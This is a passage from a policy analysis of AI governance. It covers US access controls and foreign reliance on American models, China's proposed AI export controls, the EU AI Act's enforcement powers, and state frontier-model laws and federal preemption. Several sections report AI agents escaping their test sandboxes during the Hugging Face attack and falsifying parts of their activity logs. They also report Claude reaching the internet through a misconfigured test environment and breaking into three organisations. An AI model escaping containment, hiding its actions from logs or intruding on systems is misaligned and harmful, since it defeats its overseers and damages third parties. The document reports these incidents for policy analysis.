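President Emmanuel Macron raised this problem at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch that Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended. According to National Law Review, he said that Washington's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

His concern is reasonable even for a country on good terms with Washington. Lutnick's letter gave a French hospital no more notice than a Russian agency, and the hospital had no part in the dispute about Amazon's jailbreak. The lawyers writing on Mondaq question whether businesses abroad should rely on American AI when an abrupt policy change may cut off their access. They add that American members of multinational teams might have access to a tool they could not lawfully share with foreign colleagues.

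If an emergency order replaced the letter, the Secretary could still cut off every foreign user in an afternoon, and a foreign government would have no right to be heard. The written finding, the 45-day limit and the developer's access to a court would give that government some protection. Most catastrophic dangers also do not depend on the user's nationality, so an order against one would normally have to apply to Americans too, and an administration is more likely to notice their complaints. To restrict only foreigners, the Secretary would at least have to explain why the danger came from them.

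Governments can reduce their exposure by paying for "sovereign" AI, meaning models and data centres under national control. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all have funded programmes. But National Law Review points out that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop frontier models. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

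Many national projects therefore start from models that others trained. The United Arab Emirates developed its K2 Think model from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. More than a third of the national projects built on open models use American ones. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national programme for relying on components that others had trained.

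The independence a country gains from hosting AI models locally depends on which models it hosts. If it downloads open weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch them off, although the country may have to wait for the next version. If it wants a closed American model on its own servers, the developer has to send the weights abroad, which is the transfer that export-control law can most easily restrict. In both cases the country will probably buy Nvidia chips. Washington can refuse to license the next shipment, but chips already installed keep working, whereas users lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

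An ally worried about the switch would therefore gain more from a promise about hosted access than from the repeal of controls on weights. Congress could write that promise into law by exempting named allies from any licence requirement on access, except for particular users whom BIS had reason to suspect. Foreign customers could rely on such an exemption more than on Lutnick's withdrawal letter, in which he kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

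### Use of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative for a customer who fears another letter. They handled roughly 61 percent of the tokens, or pieces of text, that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the base for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

These figures show heavy use but measure only part of the market. OpenRouter serves developers who want to switch between models, and its totals leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also give great weight to cheap models that process long documents, even if customers spend more elsewhere. Download totals include repeat downloads and downloads by people who tried a model once.

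The figures also do not show that the June order drove customers away. Chinese models had under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024, so much of their growth probably came before Lutnick's letter. By the time the US government evaluated DeepSeek's models, their downloads had already risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Better and cheaper models are a simpler explanation for growth over that period.

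It would be hard to isolate the order's effect even with weekly data. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about when Fable 5 went offline, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so a rise in traffic to Chinese models that summer could reflect the order or the new releases. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would not help much for June, because Anthropic cut off both. It would be better to test whether foreign customers moved away from American models faster than Americans did after July 1, when both groups had Fable 5 again but only foreigners had reason to fear another letter aimed at them.

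CAISI estimates that one Chinese model is about eight months behind American models and another about six, which suggests that switching to Chinese models would mean losing some capability, but a limited amount. Because the estimates cover different models, they do not show that the gap shrank by two months. The gap in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, can also be wider than the overall gap. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, which is a reason to take it seriously but does not prove that it equals them at other work.

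For many businesses, a model six or eight months old is good enough. A translation company could switch to one and lose little. A security team trying to find flaws before attackers do would lose more, and such teams were among those the June order hurt most.

### China's proposed controls

Customers who choose Chinese models because Washington could cut off access to American ones may face a similar risk from Beijing. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. China would ban some exports, including technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences for others. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces the Ministry of Commerce's explanation in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

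For the core technology of large models, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- training with at least 10^26 operations
- at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model's weights
- a place in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or volume of use

The draft's computing threshold matches the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had reached it by October 20; the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. The limit on parameters would have a more immediate effect, because four Chinese models exceed it, including Kimi K3. The top-ten test is much vaguer, because the draft does not say whose rankings count.

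The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a large model would also have to be trained on "important data" to fall under the curbs. China uses that term for data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, instead treats training data and technical thresholds as separate tests. ChinaTalk's account agrees with the law firm on the thresholds.

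China's draft treats access much as BIS did in January 2025. The ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a covered model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore be an export, but letting the customer use it through an API, an app or a website would not. If Beijing keeps to this, a bank in Jakarta could use a hosted Chinese model without a Chinese licence, whereas in June Anthropic needed an American licence to serve the bank.

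China's proposed controls would treat open models more lightly without wholly exempting them. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. New open-source releases of covered technology would qualify for automatic licences. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that these licences would let exports proceed upon registration. Even an automatic licence would give Beijing advance knowledge of a release, and perhaps an opportunity to delay it. American law does not require a developer to register before publishing weights.

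Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use. Versions they have already downloaded would keep working. ChinaTalk expects the draft to encourage companies to publish their largest models before the rules become final, which could at first increase the supply of open weights.

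Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft on November 17, two days after comments closed, but a temporary registration duty has applied since October 16. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign entity take control of it or its owner. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed such a duty while still in draft.

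China's ministry says its controls target no particular country. But it also promises extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China could still favour some partners. In November, about a month after China proposed a control-list entry for the core technology of large models, BIS deleted the American entry for model weights. An exclusivity clause in the safety law would not stop BIS from restoring that entry if it justified the control by strategic rivalry rather than imminent catastrophe.

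### Controls as bargaining matter

Governments can pause export controls in return for concessions and restore them if the deal fails. China has done this with gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs to make chips and weapons. The Chinese commerce ministry's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended, until November 27, 2026, the part of a 2024 order that had largely barred exports of these materials to the United States.

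Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must lift an emergency order once the danger has passed, so American officials could not prolong one to gain leverage in a tariff negotiation. Negotiators might regret that, but a foreign customer would see it as an advantage, because its software would not be kept offline over a trade dispute.

AI and trade are already part of the same negotiations. In September, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the US and China agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start a dialogue on AI, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls as US trade truce frays* (2026). China published draft controls on AI technology exports the next month, despite a two-month extension of the trade truce. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told the paper it was only a matter of time before Washington responded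 with restrictions. If it does, chips and closed weights would give it more leverage than chatbot access, which American companies already withhold from China.

The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports that the United States and China have set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI. To use such a line, officials have to know quickly when a model has escaped its developer's control. Export controls do not provide that information, because a licence application describes a customer and a planned transaction. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would receive an incident report about the escape within 72 hours, though they would still have to decide how much to share with Beijing.

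## What the safety laws already in force show

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of two laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic sent European Union officials reports about agents that had escaped their test environments. Officials in California, where both companies are based, concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

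### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of these models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Arab48 points out that these duties still apply if a developer publishes the model's weights.

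The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's safety rules for AI models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

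The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API, access to its weights, or anything in between, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file but may not share it with the company. Congress could adopt the same arrangement for hearings that involve secret evidence.

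In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, for example to keep a model off the market. It needs only prima facie evidence, but that evidence must point to a breach of the AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model even if its developer had followed every rule. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer with a dangerous model has probably failed to reduce its risks as the AI Act requires.

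So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, says the Commission's AI Office sent the first requests on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. More than 30 companies received requests, some of them Chinese. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

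In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

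The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not fined a developer or restricted a model.

The escapes happened during internal testing, which will complicate any case about them because the AI Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. If the companies won on the exemption, the AI Act would be much less useful against dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

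The Commission has shown that it can get information from companies based abroad, but not yet that it can stop a dangerous model quickly, as Commerce did in one afternoon.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that Illinois based its law on the other two and that only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds.

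| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration from November 2026 | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| Developers with the main duties | More than 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Similar tests of computing power and revenue |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, incident reports and third-party audits |
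| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None relies on a power to suspend a model. California does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and its law, SB 53, sets no standard for a good safety framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by honestly describing weak safeguards.

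### The attack that SB 53 missed

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. Mission Local reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

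Another clause in SB 53 might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents falsified parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI was testing them for hacking, not deception. California officials evidently read the law differently, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A legislature that wants developers to report such escapes should explicitly require it.

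Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Wiener has an interest in being proved right, and a yearly audit could easily have missed agents that misbehaved for a few weeks. The power to shut down a model would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the problem in time.

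*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and argues that California must still make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since it was one of the year's most informative incidents and fell outside the reporting duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

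California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further by using older laws. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, and he accuses the company in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

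CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta's claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and it mentions no claim under SB 53. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic's supporters made a similar complaint about Commerce in June, but in this case a judge will hear both sides before the state can restrict anything. This process is slower, and Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack.

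### Who can judge a frontier model

SB 53 leaves most of the technical judgement to developers. A government that wants to check those judgements needs people who can test a model and interpret the results. BIS has experience with chips and export licences but relies for model evaluations on CAISI, which has a $15 million budget. The extra licensing staff Kessler requested would not be a substitute for a testing laboratory.

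The EU's AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It is still building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the office will depend heavily on the companies' own accounts, though Virkkunen told ECO that even the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

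Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government and hire specialists faster. But the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act do not exist yet, and the wider AI auditing industry is young. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits, but the final law did not. While the requirement was still in the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" needed time to grow.

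Expert investigators can also do little without access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to events between June 26 and July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not set such limits, because a verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

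Outside testers can create risks. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's testing partner Irregular misconfigured an environment, which allowed Claude to reach the real internet and then break into three organisations. A licensing system for verifiers would therefore have to check their security as well as their independence.

### Assessors paid by developers

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, an assessor would depend for its income on the developer it judges.

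An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013, shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

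The Gujarat results are a good reason to restore the random assignment that Anthropic suggested in June and left out of its October draft. Rechecking would be harder for AI because evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure a model's danger, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on supervision. It would license verifiers and require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Those reports could reveal that verifiers had been captured by the companies they check, but they would not change who pays the verifiers.

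The European Commission appoints the outside experts for its own evaluations. It must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. This is a better safeguard, but it may rule out many of the people best qualified to do the work, because the field is small and people move between employers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works for the California office that receives SB 53 reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

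### What a federal law would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people use AI.

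Bonta's suit would therefore probably survive, since it relies on general laws. California might even be able to require developers to isolate dangerous tests, because Section 9 does not list containment. The bill's June discussion draft would have gone further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, with the provision expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it. Those laws would probably include a containment rule for laboratories.

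*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. How much of them it would override depends on wording that the negotiators had not published by mid-September, when they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in roughly the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, though Cimino has promised to revise those limits.

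Supporters of a single national rule argue that because developers offer the same model in every state, without federal preemption the strictest state effectively decides for people who cannot vote there. A company may also have to report one incident under several definitions and deadlines. A federal agency can also use classified evidence and deal with foreign governments. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and does not regret it, told Mission Local that it is better to regulate at the federal level.

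The three state laws closely resemble one another, so the burden of conflicting rules is easy to exaggerate. KPMG suggests that they could become a national standard in practice, but warns that some state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365. The order cannot override a state law by itself, so developers will have to keep following the state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

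The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in most respects. It requires audits, shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will replace working state laws with a weaker federal one, and some companies would face lighter duties under the Act. A developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish a framework in California. It would not have to under the FRONTIER Act, because its spending is below $1 billion.

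Enforcement could weaken too. If federal officials lacked the staff or the will to act, a state whose rules were preempted could not enforce them instead, though its attorney general could still enforce the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties. The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's draft, which gives Commerce little authority to write detailed rules. Anthropic accepted the principle in June, when it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", CNA reported.

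Trahan's planned rewrite and the SAFE AI Act would avoid most of this problem by setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. If Congress prefers one rule for the whole country, it could delay preemption until the federal duties take effect and have preemption expire after a few years, so that states would regain their powers if the federal law proved too weak.
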